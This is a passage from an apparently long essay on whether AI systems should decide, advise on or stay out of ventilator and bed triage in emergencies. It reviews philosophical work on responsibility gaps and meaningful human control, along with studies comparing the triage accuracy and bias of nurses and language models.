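The argument from consistency works even if AI predicts no better than doctors. Suppose two triage officers save equally many lives, but one is a little too hard on frail patients and the other on smokers. Whether a patient gets a bed then depends on which officer is on duty. It may also depend on how long she has been working and whether the patient reminds her of her brother. The patient could fairly complain about all of these influences, even if none of them affects the survival figures. Software that applies a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same record at any hour, and it has no personal ties to patients.

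People already accept this reasoning in law. Berber points out that legal systems require individuals to give up judging their own disputes, because people are neither impartial nor very rational about matters that concern them. Most of us regard this as an achievement, although it means we don't make some moral decisions ourselves. She suggests that handing certain decisions to machines could also be a way to overcome human partiality.

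But a clerk using a published point score could achieve most of the same consistency, so the argument supports fixed rules more than AI. A rule can also be consistently wrong. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. It wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, partly because some of its data served as proxies for race. A prejudiced model harms patients in every hospital that installs it, and so can harm more people than one prejudiced triage officer. But investigators can test a model for prejudice by running it on thousands of records, which they cannot do with an officer.

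### Responsibility gaps

Even a system that does better than doctors will sometimes pick the wrong patient, and it may then be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the mistake. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). On his account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for what it does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. This no longer works when a machine keeps learning in use, because neither can predict its behaviour.

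Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and some such failures are unavoidable when machines learn by trial and error. Society must therefore either give up these machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of what they do.

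Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible. The programmers cannot control what the aircraft has learned, and may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. The commander's orders did not determine what it would do. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them but understand too little to answer for what they do. He thinks respect for enemies requires that somebody be answerable for their deaths, since otherwise we "treat our enemy like vermin". He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

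In his later article on moral machines, Sparrow holds designers and users responsible for whatever an AI system does. This may be compatible with his earlier argument, which concerns weapons far more independent than any that existed in 2007. But anyone who uses the earlier argument against a hospital has to show that its triage system is that independent, and a program that applies a published rule plainly is not.

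In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny that even Sparrow's weapons create a gap in responsibility. They argue that whoever deploys a nearly autonomous weapon is fully responsible for the killings that follow, just as adults who arm child soldiers are. They allow for a smaller gap, in blame. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and a public official checks that they have done so. If a once-in-300-years flood then destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of the money. A single bad reaction to a drug proves nothing, so regulators have to look at the rate across everyone who takes it. Simpson and Müller's test is whether a public authority has set an acceptable failure rate and shared out the risk fairly.

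Triage software fits this model fairly well. A health authority could publish the rate of wrong rankings it will tolerate, and a hospital would have to answer for exceeding it. Ben's family might still find this unsatisfying if the system wrongly ranked him second. They would learn that the system was performing as required and that some errors like this one were expected. If a doctor had made the mistake, they could at least be angry with her, although it isn't obvious that anger at a doctor who did her best is worth preserving.

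The family might want several different things, which the phrase "responsibility gap" runs together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate them in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*:

- A *culpability gap* means that nobody deserves blame for the wrong done to Ben.
- With a *moral accountability gap*, the doctor who has to face the family cannot explain the decision, because she does not understand it herself.
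- A *public accountability gap* leaves citizens without an explanation from the health authority, perhaps because the real discretion lies with a software contractor.
- An *active responsibility gap* opens earlier, when the people who build, buy or use the system do not see it as their job to prevent harm, or are unable to.

In triage, the last of these gaps seems the most dangerous because it makes mistakes like Ben's more likely. A publicly known rule can largely close the two accountability gaps, and the culpability gap matters less if the system makes fewer mistakes.

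None of the four requires a machine that learns. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, reports that other philosophers have found possible gaps in the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Mount Erebus air crash, where the individuals involved bore some responsibility but seemingly not enough to account for all the harm. The New Orleans blackout looks similar, since MISO set how much power to cut and Entergy's controllers chose which breakers to open. Ordinary people may also be less inclined than philosophers to look for a single culprit. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that they spread responsibility across the people and machines involved.

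### Tragic choices

John Danaher, a legal scholar at what was then NUI Galway, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, which nearly everyone else in this debate treats as defects to remove or explain away. He starts from tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and whoever decides must sacrifice one. He treats ventilator triage as perhaps the clearest case. His example is a physician who can save a patient of 80 or a patient of 50 but not both, which is close to the choice the physician in Minnesota faced.

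Some philosophers deny that such choices are tragic, arguing that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the physician never had a duty to save both patients. Others say that the duty to the patient who would benefit more cancels the other duty. Danaher answers with Bernard Williams's view that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. If I believe I married on a Friday and the calendar shows that the date was a Saturday, I lose the old belief, but if I want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and go to Aruba, I still wish I had seen New York. In the same way, Williams thought, a duty remains unmet even after the right choice, and the person who chose regrets it. Philosophers call what is left a moral remainder. Danaher adds, following Lisa Tessman, that people are not interchangeable, so what the physician does for one patient cannot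 discharge what she owes the other. He thinks the problem survives even if this theory is false, because a physician who is merely unsure how to rank two duties will go on wondering whether she got it right.

According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. Some practise *illusionism*, which spares them distress but requires them to deceive themselves into thinking that nothing was lost. Others let somebody else choose, which is *delegation*. Others accept the choice as their own and live with it, which he calls *responsibilisation*. This builds character, but it also exposes people to guilt and to unfair blame for choices that had no good answer.

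Delegating hard choices to another person moves the moral burden without removing it. Facebook's content moderators spare everyone else from seeing horrific material by looking at it all day themselves. American triage committees raise the same worry, since they concentrate the hardest choices on a few officers. A machine, as far as anyone can tell, feels no distress, and there is some evidence that autonomous triage lowers clinicians' moral burden. But this relief depends on accepting a gap in responsibility, because the burden returns to the doctor if the hospital insists on tracing every choice the machine makes back to her.

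Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust, and he concedes that too much delegation could weaken our capacity for moral judgement. But Susienka counts the relief he describes as the loss, because she wants someone to bear the burden of refusing Ben. Danaher focuses mainly on the person who has to choose and says little about whether the patient is owed that person's distress.

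In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) offer a broader reason to welcome these gaps. They think being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person, even if nobody finds out and the person feels no guilt. If officials and an AI system would make equally many mistakes in deciding who qualifies for financial aid, using the AI would spare some officials from having wronged someone. This reasoning would apply to any error-prone job, whether or not its decisions are tragic. It seems a weak reason for changing how hospitals do triage, though, because an officer who makes an honest mistake under pressure has probably not done the kind of wrong that makes her life go worse.

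### Objections to Danaher's argument

A coin, like an AI system, feels no distress, and it costs less. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes right, as when sailors on a sinking raft draw lots, but he thinks many choices require weighing reasons, such as dividing a budget among hospitals. This is true of Anna and Ben, because a lottery would save fewer people than always choosing the patient with the better chance. But when two patients have identical chances, which is the purest kind of tragic choice, a lottery can do everything a machine could. Danaher's argument for machines is therefore strongest when the reasons differ enough to be worth weighing but the losing patient's claim still counts for a great deal.

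Another objection, from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, is that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for the result. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget and it goes badly, they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegation can put real moral distance between people and an outcome. Two farmers who disagree about a shared field, for example, may be right to go to an arbitrator, whatever the arbitrator decides. He also thinks nobody should be blamed for the outcome of a truly tragic choice, so delegating one removes no blame that anyone deserved. This is convincing for the choice between Anna and Ben, but it does not excuse managers who bought a system without testing it, because that was not a tragic choice.

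Institutions could also abuse the argument. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's own moral responsibility by having a technology act in one's place. Danaher discusses one of their examples, in which Facebook pointed to the complexity of its algorithms after advertisers could target antisemites. He thinks there is nothing to launder when a choice is truly tragic, and proposes that institutions openly debate whether it is before they delegate it. He would use a social insurance fund to compensate people whom the system unexpectedly harms, without having to establish who was at fault. But ventilator shortages often result from earlier decisions. A hospital that saved money by not stocking ventilators has a strong incentive to describe the resulting choices as tragic, and a debate about who should get the last ventilator may never address why there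 were too few.

The final objection Danaher considers is that machines may make the burden heavier. After journalists at ProPublica reported COMPAS's unequal error rates in 2016, researchers showed that a risk score generally cannot satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. A programmer therefore has to decide which standard to sacrifice, whereas a judge can fudge the conflict without noticing it. Danaher grants this but replies that designers can also build systems that blend many considerations without revealing how they weigh them, and that we may sometimes prefer such a system for tragic choices. This is the least attractive part of his argument, because Ben would have to accept a refusal that nobody can explain so that other people can feel better about it. Hiding the weights may also be unnecessary, because people who set them months ahead, for patients they have not met,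 already have an easier task than a doctor who must choose between two people in front of her.

### A world with less evil

Danaher defends handing over some choices to AI. Berber asks what would happen if people handed over most of the important ones. She supposes that machines come to make fewer morally wrong decisions than people do, and that people get used to relying on them and stop feeling responsible. There would be less evil in the world, but human beings would no longer act as moral agents and would only be affected by other agents' choices.

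Berber compares this with the old theological problem of why evil exists if God is good and all-powerful. One answer is that God could have prevented evil only by denying people free will, and that free will is worth the evil people do with it. Anyone who accepts this answer has a reason to refuse the machines, because human moral agency would be worth the harm it allows there too. It should be less convincing to people who would gladly use the machines. Berber notes that the cases differ, because people who stopped making moral decisions could always start again.

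Berber describes three responses: accept automated decisions and lose some agency, stop using the systems, or keep a person in charge with AI as an adviser. She finds the last most appealing in theory but doubts that it will always work, partly because people may follow advice they disagree with to avoid the extra blame for wrongly overruling it. She also says society need not choose the same response in every case. It might accept automation where hundreds of lives are at stake and refuse it where the gain is only financial.

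The dilemma is much less frightening when considered one area at a time. A doctor who never again chooses between Anna and Ben still faces many other moral decisions at work and has a life outside the hospital. When utilities installed relays, they gave up deciding which customers to disconnect in a sudden frequency collapse, and it would be odd to say that this made their engineers less than moral agents. The loss would become serious if many small delegations, each reasonable alone, added up without anyone keeping track.

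### Where the value choices go

The argument so far assumes that everyone agrees what "better" means. The main objection to letting AI decide is that somebody has to define it, and automation moves that choice from the doctor to the people who design and buy the system. Susienka argues that no system is value-neutral, because its makers choose what counts as success, where to set the cut-offs and which mistakes to tolerate. For instance, a bank that wants to avoid bad loans may prefer a model that turns away some reliable borrowers. Because these choices are made far from the people who see the output, the output can look more objective than it is.

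An example from Matthias shows how easily such a choice is mistaken for a technical one. He describes a system for detecting lung cancer in biopsies, which its designers built to miss as few cancers as possible, even though this meant more false alarms. Matthias says that the programmer did the best he could. Perhaps he did, but false alarms frighten healthy people and cost them money, and how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer is not a technical question.

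Two systems that use the same medical predictions can give the bed to different patients if their aims differ. The bed adds 50 percentage points to Anna's chance of survival and 40 to Ben's, so a system that maximises lives saved picks Anna. If Anna would live another 15 years after surviving and Ben another 35, the bed adds 7.5 expected years of life for Anna and 14 for Ben, so a system that maximises years of life picks Ben. If the software company that supplied the system set its aim and the hospital never asked about it, the company has chosen which patient gets the bed.

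Leaving information out of the data can also be a hidden value choice. The control room's AI ranks cutting Eastfield as the best option because it counts households and minutes, and its data don't include patients who use oxygen machines. Perhaps nobody ever decided that those patients did not matter, but their need for the machines has no effect on the ranking.

Supporters of AI can accept all of this and still say that their approach handles values better. Doctors make value choices too, usually in private and often without noticing. A program needs an explicit aim, so a hospital can publish it and let patients, disability groups and clinicians argue about it before anyone knows who will need a bed. The Pittsburgh rule that favours bus drivers may be wrong, but people can read it and object, whereas nobody could object in advance to the Idaho hospital giving beds to whoever phoned first.

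This is a good reply when people have written the rule and the machine only applies it, provided that buyers insist on seeing the rule. They can't assume they will be shown it, since COMPAS, for example, was a proprietary product. The reply is much weaker for a system that acts on its own judgement. Its owners could test it on thousands of invented cases and publish the results for people to debate, but its past answers would give no assurance that it will weigh Ben's case in the same way.

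## The view that AI should advise and people keep control

Someone who worries about the value choices hidden in software may still want its forecasts. One answer is for AI to estimate Anna's and Ben's chances, and perhaps recommend one of them, while a doctor decides who gets the bed. Doctors' organisations mostly favour this. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a licensed physician to review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects anyone's care. The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* (June 2026) describes AI as an assistive tool and opposes letting insurers substitute it for a physician's review. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*,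 AI tools must also work at the direction of the treating physician.

The World Medical Association accepts, though, that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks if people remain accountable. It doesn't list these tasks, so a hospital could argue that ranking patients by a published rule is one of them.

### Why split the decision

The usual argument is that people and machines are good at different things. Justin Kates and Emily Martuscello, who both work in emergency planning, make this argument in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, published by Domestic Preparedness. They say AI can analyse large amounts of data quickly, while emergency managers contribute critical thinking and a presence that the public trusts. In a full hospital, software could update every patient's survival estimate each hour, which no doctor could do. But the doctor knows things that aren't in the record,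 can weigh one aim against another, and can answer to Ben's family.

Some of these advantages probably won't last. Software that reads clinical notes and transcribes conversations may eventually have most of the information the doctor has. But she can still answer for the decision, which is a firmer reason to keep her in control.

Doctors also have duties under this view. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want clinicians to keep authority over AI, but they think a clinician who refuses, without justification, to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors is failing professionally. They would not defend a doctor who ignored Anna's 60 per cent out of dislike for computers.

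### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where policy-makers adopted it without a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person can be part of a process without controlling it. For example, someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to influence the process.

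Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger outside but cannot leave the house fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to people and machines working together.

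Their *tracking condition* requires the whole decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. A system can give right answers and still fail this condition, because the condition depends on what the system would do if things were different. They describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It classified new pictures correctly, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

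Suppose the hospital's aim is to save as many lives as possible, and its system picks Anna. To satisfy the tracking condition, it should pick Ben if his chance rises to 65 per cent, and drop Anna if she refuses intensive care. If the hospital decides to count years of life instead, the system should change its answer to match. A model that had learned to choose patients by their ward rather than by how ill they were might still pick Anna today, but it would choose wrongly once a pandemic forced the hospital to rearrange its wards.

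The control room's AI fails the condition in Eastfield because its ranking would stay the same however many patients were on oxygen machines. An operator who knows about those patients can make up for this, since the condition applies to the operator and the software together. A system can also stop tracking after it is installed. The CISA and Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns operators of essential services that their models may drift over time.

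Under the *tracing condition*, at least one person who designs or uses the system must meet two requirements. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold those effects against them. Suppose the software company's engineers know their survival model was trained on few patients over 65, but assume that doctors will allow for this. The specialist on duty accepts that she must answer to the families, but thinks the model works equally well at every age. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the choice between Anna, who is 68, and Ben is not under meaningful human control.

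Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present these as necessary conditions for control, and control does not guarantee good decisions. A hospital that told its system to favour wealthy donors could have perfect control over it. The tracking condition also does not settle whose reasons count if the specialist wants to save the most years of life and the hospital wants to save the most lives. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed 42 publications that apply the idea to health and found no robust version of it. Two-thirds of the publications gave it only a paragraph or two. Twenty-five passages named clinicians as the people in control, and only five named patients.

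### Control before the crisis

People can exercise this kind of control long before the decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but we hold him responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the point to airliners, whose collision-avoidance systems steer them apart in a split second. Pilots normally defer to the system, so much of their responsibility is to check beforehand, or have others check, that it will let them do what they ought to do.

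A hospital could do something similar before winter. Clinicians and patients could agree on what the system should aim for and how it should break ties, then test it on invented patients to see whether its answers change when they should. The hospital could also avoid using the system for the kinds of cases it handles badly.

Meaningful human control therefore does not require AI to be advisory. A frequency relay can meet both conditions if the engineers who set it understand what it will do and answer for the result, and so can triage software that assigns beds by a preset rule. So someone who wants AI to decide could accept all of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirements. Susienka could not accept them, because nobody would have endorsed refusing Ben in particular. Omeljančiuk and colleagues use "meaningful human control" for a stricter standard, which bans forced automation and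 requires that clinicians keep their authority. They base their argument for this standard on the doctor's promise to the patient, since the word "control" alone can't justify it.

### Ways to divide the work

In a simulated pandemic, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals in the Netherlands to send patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. Patients got worse while they waited. The participants tried three ways of working with a program:

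- The program gave *advice* and the participant made every decision.
- They *split the patients*. The program handled most of its share alone, passed on patients who tied for a last bed, and let the participant change who handled whom.
- The program *decided alone*, using values that the participant had stated in advance, while the participant watched and could not intervene.

Five of the seven participants ranked advice first. Six liked it least when the program decided alone, and the seventh wanted that only with the power to overrule it. When participants split the patients with the program, most found it hard to keep track, because the program could fill beds they were counting on. But one participant left patients to the program so that those patients would get care sooner.

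None of the participants felt that stating their values in advance had given them control. They may have been wrong, since an instruction can work without feeling like control. The study was small, everyone tried the arrangements in the same order, and the researchers measured participants' feelings, not effects on patient survival. But those feelings matter for the tracing condition, because people who do not feel responsible for a system have little motive to check it.

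*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) proposes a similar split for robots that search burning buildings. The robot would make routine decisions and pass on morally sensitive ones, such as whether to put firefighters at risk to reach a victim. It might recognise these from the number of victims or the danger of collapse. If it mistook a moral decision for a routine one, an overloaded operator might not notice. The split suits a burning building better than a full hospital, where there may be no routine cases, because even giving a bed to an obviously sick patient can leave the next patient without one.

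Another proposal divides the work by level. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine for triage* (2025), a review from Yonsei University in Seoul, suggests that physicians should keep assessing patients while algorithms help with bed allocation and transfers across a hospital system. This makes sense because no doctor on a ward can see every free bed in the region, and a good match might mean that a hospital doesn't have to choose between two patients. When every hospital is full, however, allocating beds means deciding who goes without. Doctors would then supply the facts while software helped to make the moral choice, the reverse of the usual argument about what each is good at. Under this proposal the algorithms only support the decision, so a regional official would presumably make it without having met either patient.

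Kates and Martuscello object to treating people and machines as separate. They draw on the engineers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who argued in 1983 that designers should treat the two as a single "joint cognitive system". Kates and Martuscello imagine a flood in which a forecasting system sends alerts straight to residents' phones and a navigation app directs them out of town before officials have issued a warning. The officials then have to check the routes and match their messages to what people have already heard. In a joint system, officials would work with the AI from the start, checking its predictions against conditions on the ground.

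This is good advice about design, since a correct forecast can still cause confusion if nobody has planned for it. But if the forecast is right, residents who leave early may be safer than those who wait for officials to confirm it. Calling people and machines one system also leaves open who prevails when they disagree. Mioch (2025) writes in *Supporting Responsible Human-AI Cooperation for Emergency Responders* that emergency services already expect their staff to pass some responsibility to AI, although the systems she studies are meant only to support decisions.

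### Values inside the advice

Splitting the decision between doctor and machine works only if the machine's part is free of contested values, or if the doctor can see those values. A score can easily hide them, as in the program that decided alone in the Dutch simulation. It gave severely ill patients three points, moderately ill patients two and mildly ill patients one. It then added or subtracted a quarter point for each preference the participant had stated about age, profession, gender and family. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care if there was room.

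Suppose a participant favoured people under 60, medical workers, women and parents. A moderately ill nurse of 40 with children would score 3 and go to intensive care. A severely ill, childless man of 65 who had worked in a shop would score 2 and go to an ordinary ward. If each preference had been worth a tenth of a point instead of a quarter, she would have scored 2.4 and he 2.6, and he would have gone to intensive care instead of her. The participant chose the preferences, but the researchers chose their weight and the cut-off. An advisory system could use the same score, and a doctor who saw only "intensive care" on the screen would not know that the recommendation depended on how much each preference was worth.

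One remedy is to show the doctor which patient comes first under each aim. The full title of *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, includes the complaint that AI "only shows me one road". But several answers take longer to read than one, and the Dutch participants mostly ignored the program's explanations because they felt rushed.

### Approval and delay

A doctor can also have final authority and not use it. Many participants took disagreement with the Dutch program's advice as a reason to change their minds, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from choices that ten non-experts had made without any limit on beds.

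Requiring a doctor to review every result may make this worse. If software rescored 200 patients every hour and a doctor spent one minute on each result, the reviews would take 80 hours of work a day. In a hospital without enough spare doctors, those doing the reviews would rush their approvals, or the hospital would have to decide which results deserve attention.

Careful review also delays treatment. Choosing Anna over Ben raises the expected number of survivors by 0.1. If waiting for a doctor lowers the chosen patient's chance of survival by one percentage point, review has to improve the choice in at least one case in ten to make up for the delay. The AI in the earlier example picked the wrong patient in two cases out of ten, so doctors would have to catch half of its mistakes without adding any of their own. They might manage that if the delay is short and they know things the AI does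 not, but probably not if patients are deteriorating quickly.

Supporters of advisory AI can exempt the most urgent cases and let preset rules govern them. This is sensible, but AI then decides in some of the highest-stakes emergencies, and supporters need a principle for limiting the exemption.

### Four questions that divide the three views

Much of the remaining disagreement is about who makes better decisions. The comparison has to include doctors with AI advice, because if they save as many patients as the AI would alone, saving lives is not a reason to replace them.

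It also matters whether a person advised by AI still decides. Someone who insists on a human decision can accept advisory AI if doctors use its advice critically. But if doctors mostly approve whatever the AI recommends, Ben waits for a doctor's decision without getting one.

It also matters what the people affected want, including whether patients would accept a lower chance of survival to have a doctor decide rather than an AI. Their answer may not settle who should decide, because a hospital can owe patients respect they have not asked for.

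Finally, supporters of all three views need an answer for emergencies in which no one has time to decide. Those who want AI to decide where it does better have the easiest answer. Supporters of advisory AI have to say whether people stay in control through a rule they set months earlier, and those who insist on a human decision have to say whether such a rule can count as one.

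## Whether people or AI make better crisis decisions

Most of the evidence on whether people or AI triage better comes from ordinary emergency departments, where nurses sort patients by urgency and researchers can study millions of their decisions. Almost everyone there is treated eventually, so a mistake usually means a longer wait, whereas a patient denied a bed in a crisis may not get another chance at one. Doctors or software that do badly at everyday triage are unlikely to do well in a crisis, but doing well at everyday triage is weaker evidence of how they would perform in one.

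### How accurately people triage

More than 70 per cent of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which ranks patients from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. A nurse picks the level from the patient's vital signs, her judgement of the risk, and a guess at how many kinds of test and treatment the patient will need. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the levels nurses assigned in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California with the care patients went on to receive. A nurse had undertriaged a patient if, for example, she assigned a low-urgency level and the patient soon needed a ventilator, and had overtriaged a patient if she assigned a high-urgency level and the patient needed almost no care.

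By this standard, nurses put 32.2 per cent of patients at the wrong level, overtriaging 28.9 per cent and undertriaging 3.3 per cent. Undertriage was rare mainly because critical illness is rare. Of the patients who turned out to need critical interventions, nurses put about a third below the top two levels, including some with strokes or septic shock.

A patient's triage level also depended on things that should not affect it. The highest undertriage rate at any hospital was three times the lowest, and nurses undertriaged and overtriaged more often outside office hours. After adjusting for other differences between patients, Sax and colleagues found that nurses were 18.5 per cent more likely to undertriage Black patients than white patients, and 4.6 per cent more likely to overtriage them. Supporters of automated triage are therefore right that human triage is inconsistent.

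The standard is harsh, because the researchers used the whole record to judge decisions that nurses made in a few minutes. Sax and colleagues thought that about two-thirds of the undertriage might have had little clinical importance, and they did not measure harm to patients. A newer version of the index also came out in 2023. But the Californian nurses were not very unusual, since *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* gives a worldwide range of 14.5 to 33 per cent.

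Using treatment as the measure of need could also hide some bias. If doctors gave Black patients less treatment than equally ill white patients, some undertriage of Black patients would have looked correct. An AI system trained on the same records could learn the same pattern.

Pandemic scoring rules make decisions within a hospital somewhat more consistent, but hospitals with different rules, such as Maryland's and Pittsburgh's, still treat the same patient differently. It is also hard to know how well these rules work in practice, because a hospital that never activates its triage committee, like the one in Idaho, has no record of how its rule performed. Walsh and colleagues therefore had to test the rules on old patient records.

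Bands also discard information. Suppose Anna and Ben fall in the same SOFA band, but Anna is more likely to survive. Pittsburgh's rule would treat them as tied and give the bed to Ben, who is younger. Over 100 such pairs, about ten fewer people would survive than if the bed always went to the patient with the better chance. A community might accept fewer survivors because the younger patients have more years ahead of them, but it should choose this deliberately rather than because its score is too coarse to tell the patients apart.

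### Tests on past patients

Researchers mainly evaluate AI triage by how often it agrees with clinicians or by how well it predicts what later happens to patients. Only the second method can show that the AI is better than the clinicians, but many recent studies of language models measure agreement.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest studies, tested seven language models on the records of 39,375 patients whom doctors had already triaged at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. It measured the models' agreement with the doctors using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. DeepSeek scored 0.467, Gemini 2.5 0.465, Claude Sonnet 4 0.402 and the fast version of GPT-5 0.176. The models generally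 rated patients as more urgent than the doctors had.

Qwen 3 and the fast GPT-5 made different mistakes when predicting whom doctors would admit to hospital. Qwen 3 identified about 79 per cent of the patients whom doctors admitted, but it would also have admitted about 43 per cent of those they sent home. The fast GPT-5 missed more than three-quarters of the patients whom doctors admitted. In an ordinary week, a hospital would much prefer Qwen's mistakes. When beds run out, though, each unnecessary admission takes a bed from another patient, so admitting people as a precaution is no longer the safe choice for everyone.

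Nedos and colleagues conclude that language models should support clinicians under supervision and not work alone. Their results don't quite establish this. If the Greek doctors made mistakes as often as the Californian nurses, a perfect model would have disagreed with them about nearly a third of the patients and looked mediocre. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and all of them used a single untuned prompt. On the other hand, the researchers left out answers in the wrong format, including 9.6 per cent of DeepSeek's, and a hospital would still have to deal with those patients.

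How people prompt a model seems to matter a great deal. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested models on 16,107 visits to a German emergency department. Agreement between the models and nurses ranged from a kappa of 0.18 to 0.75, and only a prompt that guided the model through the triage procedure step by step reached the top of that range. The models were also systematically overconfident, and their answers varied substantially in 23 per cent of cases when the researchers repeated them.

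That last result weakens the argument that machines treat similar cases alike, which holds for a fixed point score but not for a language model whose answers vary. If running the model again could have given Ben the bed, he has much the same complaint as a patient who got the wrong triage officer. A hospital could reduce the problem by running the model several times and averaging the results, or by having it extract facts from the notes and using a fixed formula to rank patients.

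Results are more favourable to AI when predictions are checked against what later happened to patients. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of models that predicted which adults would deteriorate or need critical care. The models had an average AUC of 0.874, which means that, given one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, a model would assign the higher risk to the first about 87% of the time. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison with conventional triage, AI's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120.

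But Anna and Ben are both critically ill, and judging which of them is sicker is much harder than telling either of them from someone with a sprained ankle. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to this one. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, was given the notes of two children at a time and asked which child was sicker. It was right 73 per cent of the time across 228,104 visits. It was less accurate the closer the two children were in severity, and close cases are where a triage committee most wants help.

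An AUC also leaves out the cut-off at which a hospital acts, which determines the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Ashour and colleagues estimate that, per 10,000 visits, AI might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These are projections from assumed cut-offs, not counts of actual patients. Most hospitals would probably accept the extra false alarms to miss fewer patients on a normal day, but a full intensive-care unit might need a different cut-off.

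Some consumer tools make far more dangerous mistakes. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, cite a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public, undertriaged 51.6 per cent of true emergencies, meaning it rated them as less urgent than they were. In their own test, OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, tended to err towards caution. Such figures need careful comparison because researchers define the errors differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports undertriage rates from 2 to 17.2 per cent, and suggests that the lowest may reflect a definition that counted only harmful errors.

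### Whether AI is fairer

The evidence on bias is thinner than the evidence on accuracy. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models handled missing data and changes in the mix of patients better than conventional machine learning did, but it also found bias across combinations of sex and race. Nedos and colleagues couldn't check for ethnic bias because the Greek hospital did not record ethnicity.

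It is not clear whether replacing nurses with AI would narrow the racial gap that Sax and colleagues measured. A model is easier to test for prejudice than a nurse, but the Californian study shows that researchers with enough records can detect bias in human triage too. A hospital that finds bias can retrain its nurses as well as its software.

### Tests on new patients

A model that does well on old records may do worse on new patients, because those records may have been completed after triage and the model was tested without anyone waiting for its answer. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 20 studies, found only eight that tested AI on patients as they arrived or in live use, mostly at single hospitals. Where researchers validated tools at several sites, performance fell from earlier benchmarks, though deaths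 among high-risk patients still fell meaningfully. Other tools sped up treatment for heart attacks or found more cases of hepatitis C, but finding an illness is a different task from choosing between two patients who both have it.

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict whether each patient would be admitted, and compared their predictions with those of a model trained on 1.8 million earlier visits. The comparison covered 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. The model was right 85.4 per cent of the time and the nurses 81.6 per cent. The model also identified 70.8 per cent of the patients who were admitted, compared with 64.8 per cent for the nurses.

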